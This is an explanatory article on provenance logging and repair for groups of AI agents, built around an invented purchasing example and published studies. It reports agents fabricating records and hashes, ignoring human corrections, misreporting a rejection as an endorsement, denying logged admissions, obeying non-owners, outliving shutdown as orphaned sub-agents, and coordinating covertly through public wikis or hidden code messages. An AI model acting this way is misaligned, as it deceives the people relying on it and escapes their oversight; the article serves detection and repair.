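# Provenance and repair in groups of interacting AI agents

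## What provenance and repair mean for a group of AI agents

Provenance is the history of who or what made a thing, from what, and by which steps. *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, defines it as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering a piece of data. AI agents in a group pass messages, share files and delegate work, so one agent's output becomes another's premise, and a mistake can spread widely before anyone notices its effects. By then the final output may carry no sign of where the mistake began. Good provenance records let an investigator trace a bad result back to its origin and a bad input forward to everything that relies on it. The next step is repair, which means undoing the damage as far as possible and making a repeat less likely.

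### Agents and the channels between them

An *agent*, in this field, is a large language model inside a software loop. The model plans a step, acts through tools such as a web search or a payment system, observes the result and plans again. The software that runs this loop is the *harness*. Because the harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back as text, it is a natural place to keep records. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts.

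Agents form a group once one of them can affect what another does or knows. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count any channel that allows this as a link, including structured calls between programs, messages in ordinary language and folders that both agents read and write. A *handoff* occurs when one agent passes a task, message or result to another. *Shared memory* is any store that several agents use. It needs particular care because an agent can pick up another's mistake there without the two exchanging a message.

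Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that as of mid-2026 companies had plenty of AI agents but few systems that deliberately connected them. Coding tools that start worker agents for parts of a job were one exception. Employees' AI assistants also came into contact through shared documents, calendars and code. When customer-facing agents handed work to one another, usually only one was active at a time and it received the whole original context, which left little room for misunderstanding.

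### A constructed example: five purchasing agents

The following example describes an invented system, deliberately more connected than most in use today. A company wants 500 boxes of an item that two suppliers, X and Y, both sell. It runs five agents. Scout reads supplier pages, Keeper maintains a price table in shared memory, Planner decides what to buy, Buyer places orders, and Reporter writes forecasts and summaries. The agents leave eight records, which makes ten with the two supplier pages.

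| Record | Content | Made by | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | X's page: €21 a box | Supplier X | – |
| r2 | Y's page: €18 a box | Supplier Y | – |
| r3 | Note: "X €12" (wrong) | Scout | r1 |
| r4 | Note: "Y €18" | Scout | r2 |
| r5 | Price table | Keeper | r3, r4 |
| r6 | Decision to buy 500 boxes from X | Planner | r5 |
| r7 | Order to X | Buyer | r6 |
| r8 | Budget forecast | Reporter | r5 |
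| r9 | Weekly summary | Reporter | r6, r8 |
| r10 | Note on Y's delivery times | Planner | r2 |

Scout swapped two digits. Planner's choice is sensible given the table it had, because X looks €6 a box cheaper than Y there. X is actually €3 a box more expensive. A record's *downstream records* are all the records that depend on it, directly or through other records. For instance, the forecast r8 has one downstream record, the weekly summary r9.

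### Log, trace, graph and audit trail

A *log* is a list of events that a program writes as it runs, in time order and often with several jobs interleaved. A *record* is one logged item (an input, a message, a memory entry, a decision, an action), and a *trace* is all the records of one run, in order. A trace shows that Keeper wrote its table after Scout wrote its notes, but it may not show whether the table came from the notes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, points out that chronological lists often leave such connections implicit. In the survey's scheme, time order alone never counts as a connection.

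A *provenance graph* connects records with typed links that show what an agent used, what it did and what it derived its outputs from. PROV-DM provides the usual vocabulary, starting with three classes. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a web page, a note or a price table. An *activity* is something that happens over time and acts on entities, such as reading a page or placing an order. An *agent* in PROV is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, so the term covers people and companies as well as AI agents. Seven core links join these classes.

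| PROV link | What it joins | In the purchasing group |
|---|---|---|
| used | activity to entity | Scout's reading used r1 |
| wasGeneratedBy | entity to activity | r3 came out of that reading |
| wasInformedBy | activity to activity | Keeper's update drew on Scout's reading, through r3 |
| wasDerivedFrom | entity to entity | r5 derives from r3 and r4 |
| wasAttributedTo | entity to agent | r3 is Scout's |
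| wasAssociatedWith | activity to agent | Buyer had charge of the ordering |
| actedOnBehalfOf | agent to agent | Buyer acted for the company |

All ten records in the purchasing table are entities, and its last column holds only derivations. A full provenance graph would also include the activity that produced each record.

Derivation requires some influence, so an activity can use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first. W3C's example is an artist who mixes a paint but never puts it on the canvas. Likewise, if Planner still had the price table in its context when it wrote the delivery note r10, the harness would log the table as an input, though nothing in the note came from it. Wang and colleagues therefore separate links that a harness can log directly, such as use and generation, from links that a person or a model has to judge afterwards, such as whether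 one record depended on another. An agent's account of its sources is even weaker evidence, since a model may cite a passage it did not use.

A link also doesn't guarantee that the content at either end is correct. In the survey's example, a false memory entry can cause an action even though it supports nothing. Scout's note r3 derives from r1, but r1 contradicts it.

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended the W3C model to AI agents in *PROV-AGENT*. Prompts and responses become entities, tool runs and model calls become activities, and an AI agent is a subtype of the PROV agent. The graph is meant to show which data led an agent to a decision, which later outputs a given interaction affected, and where erroneous data originated and through whom it spread. Their test case was metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent picks the control setting for each layer.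 Each decision feeds the next, so one hallucinated judgement could affect the rest of the print. They demonstrated that the queries work but did not measure how often they find the true source of an error, and the live feed from the printer's sensors to the simulation was still under development.

An *audit trail* is a trace that someone keeps and protects so that a person other than its author can check it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines the term as a chronological, tamper-evident record that ties technical events to owners and approvals. The paper covers the life of a language model, from training data to deployment, but its definition also applies to a single run of several agents. In one of its scenarios, a bank's mortgage assistant has steered a customer towards an unsuitable product. The bank needs to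 know which model version was live, which prompts it used and who approved it. In many current deployments, it would have to search experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads to find out. Agent traces mostly fall short of the paper's standard too. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper protection in the descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they reviewed. Without that protection, anyone relying on a trace has to trust that whoever holds it hasn't altered it.

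### Why a correct answer is weak evidence

Records of the process matter even when the final answer is right, because an unsound process can still produce a right answer, and a judge who reads only the answer may have no way to tell. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk where the agent must check eligibility before it refunds anyone. If the agent skips the check for a customer who happens to be eligible, the refund and the reply are the same as if it had checked. Mohammadi injected 200 faults, of four types, that leave the reply unchanged. A language model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often. When told to check each step, the same model caught all 200 faults and raised no false alarms on 100 fault-free runs.

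These were single faults in scripted runs, and real faults will be messier. A smaller model with the same step-by-step instructions flagged every clean run as faulty, so access to the steps helps little unless the model reading them is competent.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied mistakes that agents make unprompted. They re-examined runs that had counted as successes on τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. About 27% of GPT-5's successes involved at least one violation, such as a misstated policy, invented data or a disallowed action. For Mistral-Large-3 on the airline tasks, the figure was 78%. A language model judged the runs, but the researchers checked all 131 flagged airline cases by hand and upheld roughly 94% to 95% of them. The test was strict, since one misstated rule disqualified a run just as an unauthorised refund would.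 The 78% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many customers were harmed, though it is a fair measure of how many runs with violations can be counted as successes.

Search agents show the same gap. In *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, Jeon, Yoo and Lee (2026) graded 500 runs of the search agent Search-R1 on each of three sets of multi-step questions. The reasoning was free of errors in 80.4%, 44.9% and 56.3% of the runs that ended in a correct answer, though the last figure is based on fewer than 60 correct answers. A model can reach a correct answer through memorisation, spurious correlation or errors that cancel out (*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, 2026). It can also answer correctly but overstate its evidence. In a case from *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), an agent gave the correct essay title but wrongly claimed to have verified every constraint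 independently.

Those are all single agents, and the evidence for groups is thinner. *MAMath-Bench* (2026) scores multi-agent mathematics systems on both final answers and intermediate milestones. A system built on debate did substantially better than a rival on final answers but did not consistently reach the reference milestones. This is suggestive at best, because a problem may have several valid solutions, so a missed milestone isn't necessarily an unsound step.

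A plainer reason to worry about groups is that other agents may reuse the unsound step after the answer is given. Suppose Scout had misread Y's page instead, and noted "Y €12". Planner would have chosen Y, which really is the cheaper supplier, and anyone who checked the decision would have approved it. The wrong price would still be in Keeper's table, and a forecast for 500 boxes at that price would be €3,000 too low.

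### Error, failure, cascade and repair

An *error* is a wrong record or step, such as r3. A *failure* is an outcome that falls short of what the principal wanted, such as boxes that cost €10,500 at X's listed price when Y lists them for €9,000. Many errors never lead to a failure, and some failures are not caused by any single error. Reid and colleagues, for example, describe harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions. A *cascade* is a failure in which other agents accept one agent's error and build on it.

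Reid and colleagues describe a real case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look it up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

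Deleting that file would not have been enough, because by then the agents had also stored the belief in their own memories. Full repair means stopping the harm, correcting the state, offsetting outside effects and changing the rules. Someone can stop the harm by *quarantining* a suspect record or agent, which keeps it out of use while it is checked. Correcting the state means fixing the stored records, including those that rely on the bad one. The bluntest method is *rollback*, which restores an earlier saved state. Rolling back a company's own files cannot recall an order that a supplier has already received, so outside effects like this need *compensation*, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a cancellation. Wang and colleagues list retrying, compensating, rolling back and repairing affected state among the uses of provenance. They do not list changing the rules, but without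 a rule change Scout could swap the same two digits again and nothing would stop the order.

Who can carry out a repair depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers, based on the weakest governance shared by any two interacting agents. Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent and sets the rules for all of them. Under *federated governance*, several organisations run their own agents but accept shared rules and use shared infrastructure. Under *open governance*, which the report calls open environments, no common authority exists, and each side starts from distrust and verifies what it can. The purchasing group falls under singular governance, but this can easily change without anyone noticing. If supplier X uses its own agent to handle Buyer's order, the company no longer governs every agent in the system.

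## Which failures the records must reveal

Researchers often classify the failures of agent groups with MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. Six expert annotators examined seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. They refined the categories over several rounds until their labels largely matched, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and missing or poor checks on the work. According to Reid and colleagues' summary, roughly a third of the failures were miscoordination between agents. Agents strayed from the task, withheld information, didn't ask for clarification or acted against their own stated reasoning.

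That share depends on how much the agents communicate. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies agents that consult stronger models, applied MAST to failed runs on SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark. Failures to check work properly were common in every set-up. Imposing consultation from outside added many cases in which agents ignored another agent's input, which cannot happen when an agent works alone.

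Rare failures are easy to miss in a small sample. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. A sample of 50 runs included all the broader categories but only about 81% of the detailed types, and finding 99% of them took 2,000 runs. Sycophancy and misread tool output were among the rarest types. MAST also starts from failed tasks, but a group can finish its task and still leak a client's data or exceed its permissions. Reid and colleagues' catalogue covers those cases too.

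### Misread handoffs

In a misread handoff, the receiver understands a message differently from the sender. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on accurately but leaves out the departure airport and the cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books business class from the wrong airport. Nothing in the logged message is false, so to find the fault, an investigator needs a record of what the booking agent took the message to mean, which Reid and colleagues call interpretation logging. That record is still only the agent's own account, so it may be wrong.

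In the purchasing group, Planner might write only "500 from X", and Buyer might order 500 pallets. Anyone who compared the decision r6 with the order r7 would see the mismatch, and a form with a required field for the unit would probably have prevented it. But a form can't help when two organisations use the same word differently. If X's agent takes "delivery date" to mean the day the goods leave the warehouse, both companies' logs will hold the same date, so the disagreement won't appear in either.

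Unasked questions are harder to spot than wrong statements because a trace has no entry for them, so the reader has to know that a question should have been asked. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) grouped failed joint tasks by what the agents had neglected. In 109 cases the agents moved without confirming the layout of a puzzle, and in 33 they did not clarify conflicting constraints.

### False consensus

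A common safeguard is to ask several models the same question and trust the answer if they agree. The purchasing company, for instance, might have a second agent read X's page and accept a price only when both agents' notes match. This works well if the two agents make unrelated mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that different models often make the same mistakes. They compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard from Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company,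 and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mixing suppliers therefore protects less against shared errors than one might hope.

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not mean that most agreed answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and they pick wrong options at random, they agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong one 1.3% of the time, so about one agreed answer in 49 is wrong. Now suppose the models tend to miss the same questions, so that both are wrong on 12% of all questions instead of 4%, and that they pick the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. They then agree on the right answer 72% of the time and on a wrong one 7.2% of the time, so one agreed answer in 11 is wrong. An agreed answer is still more reliable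 than a single model's answer, which is wrong one time in five, but agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if the errors were independent.

Models' errors can overlap even more in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weak models could pull a vote below the best model's score even without shared errors, so the 87% is better evidence of overlap than the vote's score.

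Agents that see one another's answers can also persuade each other to abandon a correct one. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting group in which peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view. To detect this, the harness has to save each agent's answer before that agent sees the others. It also has to link each answer to its sources, because if both price notes derive from one saved copy of X's page, an error in that copy will appear in both.

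A log of a run cannot show that two models acquired the same misconception in training, and the models' names may not reveal it either. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A model that checks other agents' work can share their misconceptions. In the researchers' tests, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too.

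### Drift in shared understanding

Drift occurs when a group's shared files, terms and assumptions gradually move away from the facts or from what the principal meant, even though each agent reasons sensibly from the information it has. It can begin with one fabrication, as it did with the AI Village's contact list.

In May and June 2025, the Village's agents were trying to write a story called *Resonance* and celebrate it at an in-person event with 100 people. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, by the project's organisers, describes how o3, which was supposed to find a venue, had already invented a budget and a phone before it invented the list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 mistook o3's request to look up the list for an instruction to create a file, and named the empty file "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". The agents ran for two hours a day, so the four-day search that followed took each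 of them about eight hours.

The search produced more false evidence. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline written by a language model that may contain errors, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes (fingerprints computed from a file's contents) for files that did not exist. Claude Opus 4 tried to "rebuild" the list from its mailbox and ended up with the agents' own addresses and the help desk's. Sonnet's version included three venues, and o3 eventually added some media outlets.

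The agents kept searching after people corrected them, and an organiser later had to correct their related belief that the event's sign-up form had lost responses. He explained that one agent had probably hallucinated the responses and all the agents had then recorded them in memory. Accounts differ on how the search ended. According to AI Digest's recap, the agents gave up after four days, while Reid and colleagues write that a human stepped in.

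A tag recording who made the file and from what evidence would have exposed it. In PROV's terms, the file's wasGeneratedBy link would lead to Sonnet's own "create file" action, and the file would have no wasDerivedFrom link. A similar check would have caught the hashes, because the harness would have no record of a command that computed them.

But the agents might well have ignored the tag. They had already disregarded people who told them the list was imaginary, and a line of metadata is easier to overlook. The tag would also have stayed on the file while the belief moved into the agents' memories. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account of the Village, describes how agents repeatedly condense their own notes. After enough summaries, the notes keep the conclusion but lose the doubts and the evidence behind it.

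Agents may distrust an accurate record even when someone shows it to them. In a sabotage game that Kozobarich followed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having admitted it. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet kept denying it, and by the end of the day the group had lost confidence in its own records. In another incident, agents spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated and took a human's correction as gaslighting, although their logs proved only that they had searched for it.

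An origin tag is also little help when the source is real but an agent misreports it. The charity Heifer International politely rejected, by email, a tool the Village's agents had built to check who qualifies for benefits. The agents treated the reply as an endorsement and recorded it as one in memory. By the end of the campaign, they were telling prospects that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. A tag on that claim would have pointed to a genuine email from Heifer, and might have made the claim more convincing to anyone who didn't open the email.

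Newer models may be less prone to this. The AI Village's review of 2025 found that models from late in the year were more truthful and that GPT-5.2 did not invent resources the way o3 had. The review also warns that the Village shows what can happen, not how often. The dispute over the logs involved newer models than the contact list did, so relying on better models alone would be unwise. A safer design has the harness act on the tag, for example by keeping a file with no source out of the agents' plans until someone has checked it.

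### Confused deputies and sub-agents left running

A *confused deputy* is an agent that uses its own permissions to carry out a request from someone who lacks them. Suppose Scout, which may only read web pages, sends Buyer the message "Order 500 boxes from X". Buyer is allowed to place orders, so the supplier receives a valid order and the log records an order from an authorised agent. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this, because developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind a prompt. In *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study of agents in live use, agents complied with requests from people who did not own them.

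The log has to connect the order to the request, the requester and the permission that applied when Buyer acted. A permission check from the start of the job isn't enough, because the company may have withdrawn the permission since then. With those links, an investigator can see that the request began with Scout. The log still won't show whether the company would have wanted the order anyway. An agent without permission could also get around this by launching a new agent that has it. To catch this, the harness must record who started each agent and with what permissions.

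Those start records also reveal *orphaned* sub-agents, which keep running after someone has stopped the agent that launched them. Planner might start a sub-agent to watch Y's price and buy if it falls. If the company then shuts Planner down, the sub-agent could still place an order weeks later. A start record with no matching stop record suggests an orphan, though a crash may leave the same gap. The harness has no start record for a sub-agent launched on an outside service.

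### Leakage between principals

An agent that works for several principals may reveal one principal's information to another. If the purchasing group also bought for a second company, Reporter might mention the first company's forecast in the second company's weekly summary. In tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024), cited by Reid and colleagues, models leaked private details in roughly 40% of multi-party meeting summaries, despite explicit privacy instructions. Newer models may do better, but Yang and colleagues (2026), also cited by Reid and colleagues, found that models become much worse at withholding information as conversations get longer.

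For an investigator to trace a leak, the harness must label each input with its owner and each outgoing message with its recipient. The investigator can then look for messages to one company that drew on the other's data. If both companies' data sat in the same context, every message will appear to have drawn on both, so someone has to read the messages. A search for copied text will find the forecast figure but miss a sentence like "another customer is planning a large order". Giving each principal a separate context would prevent many of these leaks and make the rest easier to trace.

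### Coordination through unrecorded channels

Agents can also coordinate through channels the harness doesn't monitor, as METR (2026) found when it examined the message board that agents used in the July 2026 OpenAI incident. Import AI (2026) reports that researchers found 18,000 posts on a public wiki from agents whose task allowed them to read the web but not write to it. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports hints that many other wikis were involved.

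A harness that records only direct messages between agents will miss any that they exchange through an outside website. It needs to log every outgoing request in full, including those that appear only to fetch a page, because an agent can put text into the address it requests. Even then, the replies may be on a website that the company doesn't control, where someone else can edit or delete them.

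Agents could also hide messages inside text that the harness does record. Investigators looking for hidden messages may see them where there are none. In the Village's sabotage game, agents tried to slip references to eggs into a program. DeepSeek mistook untidy indentation in GPT-5's code for a hidden egg message, and the group voted GPT-5 out. According to Kozobarich, the indentation contained no hidden message. Rewording every message before delivery would break many hidden codes, though Reid and colleagues caution that it would not break all.

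### Harm with no single cause

In some failures, each step is reasonable on its own, but together the steps cause harm. Suppose the group buys from Y at €18 a box. Keeper adds 10% to the price in case it rises, Planner adds 10% to the quantity in case some boxes arrive damaged, and Reporter adds 10% to the budget as a reserve. The company sets aside €11,979 for an order that should cost €9,000. A reader who checked the records one at a time might approve all three margins.

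In the AI Village, agents had access to a tool for hiring people to do physical tasks, and one of them proposed a scavenger hunt. Others added time capsules, environmental sensors, QR codes and a relay across 24 time zones, and praised each new idea. Within five minutes the plan had grown too elaborate and failed. A complete transcript shows who added what, but the failure came from the additions combined.

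Reid and colleagues call this *diffuse causation* and distinguish it from two other reasons an investigation may fail to name a cause: gaps in the record, and a complete record that is hard to interpret. Better records and analysis help with both. When causation is diffuse, the accurate finding is that the agents caused the harm together. An investigator can reach that finding only by comparing the combined result with the original goal, so the trace has to include the goal. It also helps if the company has named someone in advance to answer for the combined result.

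### Records, blind spots and first responses

| Failure | Record or link that shows it | What a complete log can still miss | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread handoff | The message, the receiver's stated interpretation and its action | Words that mean different things to each side; questions nobody asked | Pause the task and ask the sender |
| False consensus | Each agent's first answer, linked to its sources | Misconceptions that models share from training | Check the original source |
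| Drift in shared understanding | Origin tags and earlier versions of shared files | A real source that an agent misreported | Quarantine the file and check it against outside evidence |
| Confused deputy | The original requester and the permission in force at the time | Whether the principal would have wanted the action | Block the action and ask the principal |
| Sub-agents left running | A start record with no matching stop record | Sub-agents launched on outside services | Stop the sub-agents and withdraw their access |
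| Leakage between principals | The owner of each input and the recipient of each message | Which data in a mixed context shaped the message | Hold further messages and separate the contexts |
| Unrecorded channels | Every outgoing request in full | Codes inside ordinary text; replies stored elsewhere | Save a copy, then cut off the channel |
| Harm with no single cause | All the contributing decisions beside the original goal | A decisive step, because none exists | Halt the joint process and review the total |

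## How one agent's error spreads to others

### From a wrong note to a stored belief

A cascade typically has five steps: an agent makes an error, the agent passes it on, another agent accepts it, an agent restates it with more confidence, and the group stores it. In the purchasing group, Scout notes "X €12", and Keeper accepts the note without opening X's page. Planner decides to buy from X, and Reporter might then call X "our cheapest supplier" in the weekly summary. If the summary goes into shared memory, agents will read the claim next week as background knowledge, with no sign that it came from Scout's note.

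An error is hard to trace because its wording changes as it passes between agents. Decision r6 depends on the wrong price, €12, but doesn't contain that figure, so a search for it would miss the decision. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, therefore count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim or if its conclusion would no longer hold without it.

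Errors spread more easily when they are worded confidently. Xie and colleagues inserted false claims into the messages of six agent frameworks. Claims stated plainly rarely affected the final output, though in one setting they did so in 47% of runs. Claims presented as official policy affected it in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. The researchers chose that wording to persuade, so an ordinary summary will probably do less harm. But a summary that drops an attribution such as "according to Scout" also makes a claim sound more certain.

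### A simple model of spread

Call any agent that holds the error a carrier. Whether the error spreads depends on how many new carriers each carrier creates. A constructed model, similar to those for infectious diseases, gives this number:

**new carriers per carrier = readers × chance of acceptance × (1 − chance that a check catches it)**

Suppose each agent's output has 4 readers, and each reader accepts the error with probability 0.5. If checks catch 60% of the accepted errors, each agent with the error passes it to 4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 others on average, and the error dies out. If checks catch only 40%, the average is 1.2, and the number of agents with the error grows. The threshold is a catch rate of 50%, at which each agent passes the error to one other on average.

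An error that dies out can still do damage. If each agent carrying the error passes it to 0.8 others on average, one carrier leads to an average of four others before the spread ends. If each passes it to 1.2 others on average, one carrier leads to about 9 others after five rounds and 31 after ten.

The model assumes that every reader is new to the error, that each carrier passes it on for only one round, that the chances stay constant, and that checks succeed or fail independently. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. For instance, a group of five agents soon runs out of new readers, so the error stops spreading once every agent holds it.

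Errors spread more easily when checkers share the author's blind spots. Suppose the 60% catch rate comes from a checker that catches 90% of two thirds of the errors and none of the rest, because it has the same misconceptions as the author. Each carrier still produces 0.8 new carriers on average. But for the errors the checker can't detect, each carrier produces 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2, so the number of new carriers doubles every round. Adding a second checker would raise the catch rate from 60% to 84% if its misses were unrelated to the first one's, but only to 66% if it had the same blind spots.

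The assumption that carriers pass an error on for only one round fails when the error is stored. Until Keeper's table is corrected, every agent that opens it sees the wrong price.

### What happens when agents keep the error

In Xie and colleagues' model, carriers go on spreading a claim until they drop it. Let *p* be the probability that an agent holds the false claim in a given round. The chance that a carrier passes the claim to one of its readers in that round is *β*. The chance that a carrier drops the claim, through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check, is *δ*. Then:

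**next *p* = (1 − *δ*) × *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q***

Here *q* is the chance that at least one of the agents an agent reads passes the claim on to it. If *β*, the chance that a single carrier does so, is 0.37, then *q* is 37% with one carrier, 60% with two and 75% with three. Repetition therefore makes an agent more likely to adopt a claim, even if every repetition goes back to the same source.

While few agents carry the claim, the number of carriers grows if *β* × *ρ* > *δ*. The *spectral radius*, *ρ*, measures how strongly the network's connections feed back into one another. If every agent reads the same number of others, *ρ* is that number. The simple model above is the special case where *δ* is 1, because every carrier drops the error after one round.

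Whether an error keeps spreading depends strongly on how long agents retain it. With 4 readers, an acceptance chance of 0.5 and a catch rate of 0.6, *β* × *ρ* is 0.8. The error dies out if carriers forget it after one round. If only 2.5% of carriers drop it each round, it grows, and checks would have to catch almost 99% of accepted errors to stop it.

The 2.5% is the highest of Xie and colleagues' estimates for four layouts, and the lowest is zero. These estimates are rough because they come from curves that rise until most agents hold the claim, and such curves provide little information about how agents recover. The threshold can also miss errors that spread along a strictly one-way chain. There *ρ* is zero, so the formula predicts no growth, but an error can still travel the whole length of the chain. Xie and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

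### Spread through chains, hubs and open discussion

To study how a claim spreads, Xie and colleagues put a plausible but outdated notice about a moved data source into the first agent's instructions. In chains (LangChain and MetaGPT), the claim passed from one agent to the next. In star layouts (LangGraph and CrewAI), where a central agent directs the others, it reached the workers after the central agent adopted it. In meshes (AutoGen and CAMEL), where agents broadcast to one another, nearly all of them adopted it within three message steps. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the claim, even where one was assigned to review the work.

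This was a hard test for the agents because developers train models to follow instructions, and no model could have learned the data's new location in training. The result shows how far a false claim can spread when agents trust it, but it is a poor estimate of how often ordinary errors go uncorrected.

In the star layouts, a claim that began with the central agent reached every agent in both frameworks. When it began with a worker, the infection rate was 16% in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. In the purchasing group, Keeper's table has the central role because both Planner and Reporter read it.

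Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse over time. When they intervened at step 2, an average of one round of work already contained the error, compared with 3.9 rounds at step 6. Late correction therefore leaves more to clean up, but this doesn't show that agents resist correction more strongly, since any error left alone for longer will affect more rounds.

### Screening claims between agents

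Xie and colleagues' remedy is a software layer that intercepts each message before delivery. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into individual claims, and a second model compares them with a *lineage graph*, which stores earlier claims, their sources and how they depend on one another. The layer releases claims that follow from confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the layer returns the message and the evidence to the agent that wrote it for a rewrite. After a limited number of failed rewrites, it leaves the claim out.

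Most new claims will neither follow from confirmed ones nor contradict them. The light setting forwards these claims with an uncertainty tag. The balanced setting verifies only those from influential agents, such as agents that summarise or decide, and the strict setting verifies all of them. The table gives averages over three frameworks and three ways of wording the false claim.

| Method | Final output free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable, clean result | Seconds per usable, clean result |
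|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Guard on whole messages (AGrail) | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Guard on message routes (CFG) | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Lineage layer, light | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Lineage layer, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Lineage layer, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The two guards kept the false claim out of most outputs but usually left nothing usable. Splitting messages into claims helps because the layer can reject one sentence and keep the rest. In some cases, though, the layer did worse than the averages suggest. In LangGraph, for example, the light setting kept only 58% of outputs clean when the false claim looked like official policy.

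Detection barely helped unless the layer could also block a claim. With blocking switched off, 3% of outputs were clean, compared with 2% with no protection. The run without blocking also used nearly five times as many tokens as the unprotected run.

The layer also depends on the accuracy of the claims it treats as confirmed. GPT-4o-mini verified claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and a company with patchier records should expect worse results. A false confirmation would be especially harmful, because if "X €12" entered the graph as confirmed, the layer would release every restatement of it and reject the correct price as a contradiction.

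### When later agents correct errors

Errors can shrink as they move along a chain of agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis and black holes. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. They gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1 for how poorly its claims matched reference facts, partly using a language model as judge. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last.

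They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35% of them and weakened another 19%. About 21% were hallucinations that survived unchanged, and 7% were ones that got worse. But some of the apparent improvement came from agents saying less. They deleted or wrongly "corrected" 15% of the claims, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

The fall in the score also exaggerates how much the agents corrected one another. Judging from the published averages, GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third, so the model changed along with the position. In a smaller but more informative comparison of six model orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first and about 0.33 when it went last, so seeing earlier answers does seem to have helped. The study reports no results for deliberately planted errors, so its scores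 can't be compared directly with Xie and colleagues' figures.

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, gave 673 multiple-choice questions to eight line-ups of a planner, an executor and a critic. The planner, despite its name, proposed an answer, the executor solved the question with that answer in view, and the critic could revise the result. With the answer key, Barrak could count how often each agent repaired a wrong answer or made a right one wrong.

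On AGIEval, a set of exam questions, GPT-4o got about 40% of its first answers wrong. When GPT-4o also acted as executor and critic, 23% of the final answers were wrong. When Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took those roles, 9% were wrong. Gemini alone got 8% wrong, so it may have mostly answered the questions afresh, and the improvement may not be due to mixing models. Agents rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. This happened most often with Claude as critic, on 1.9% of questions. All three models are now old, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

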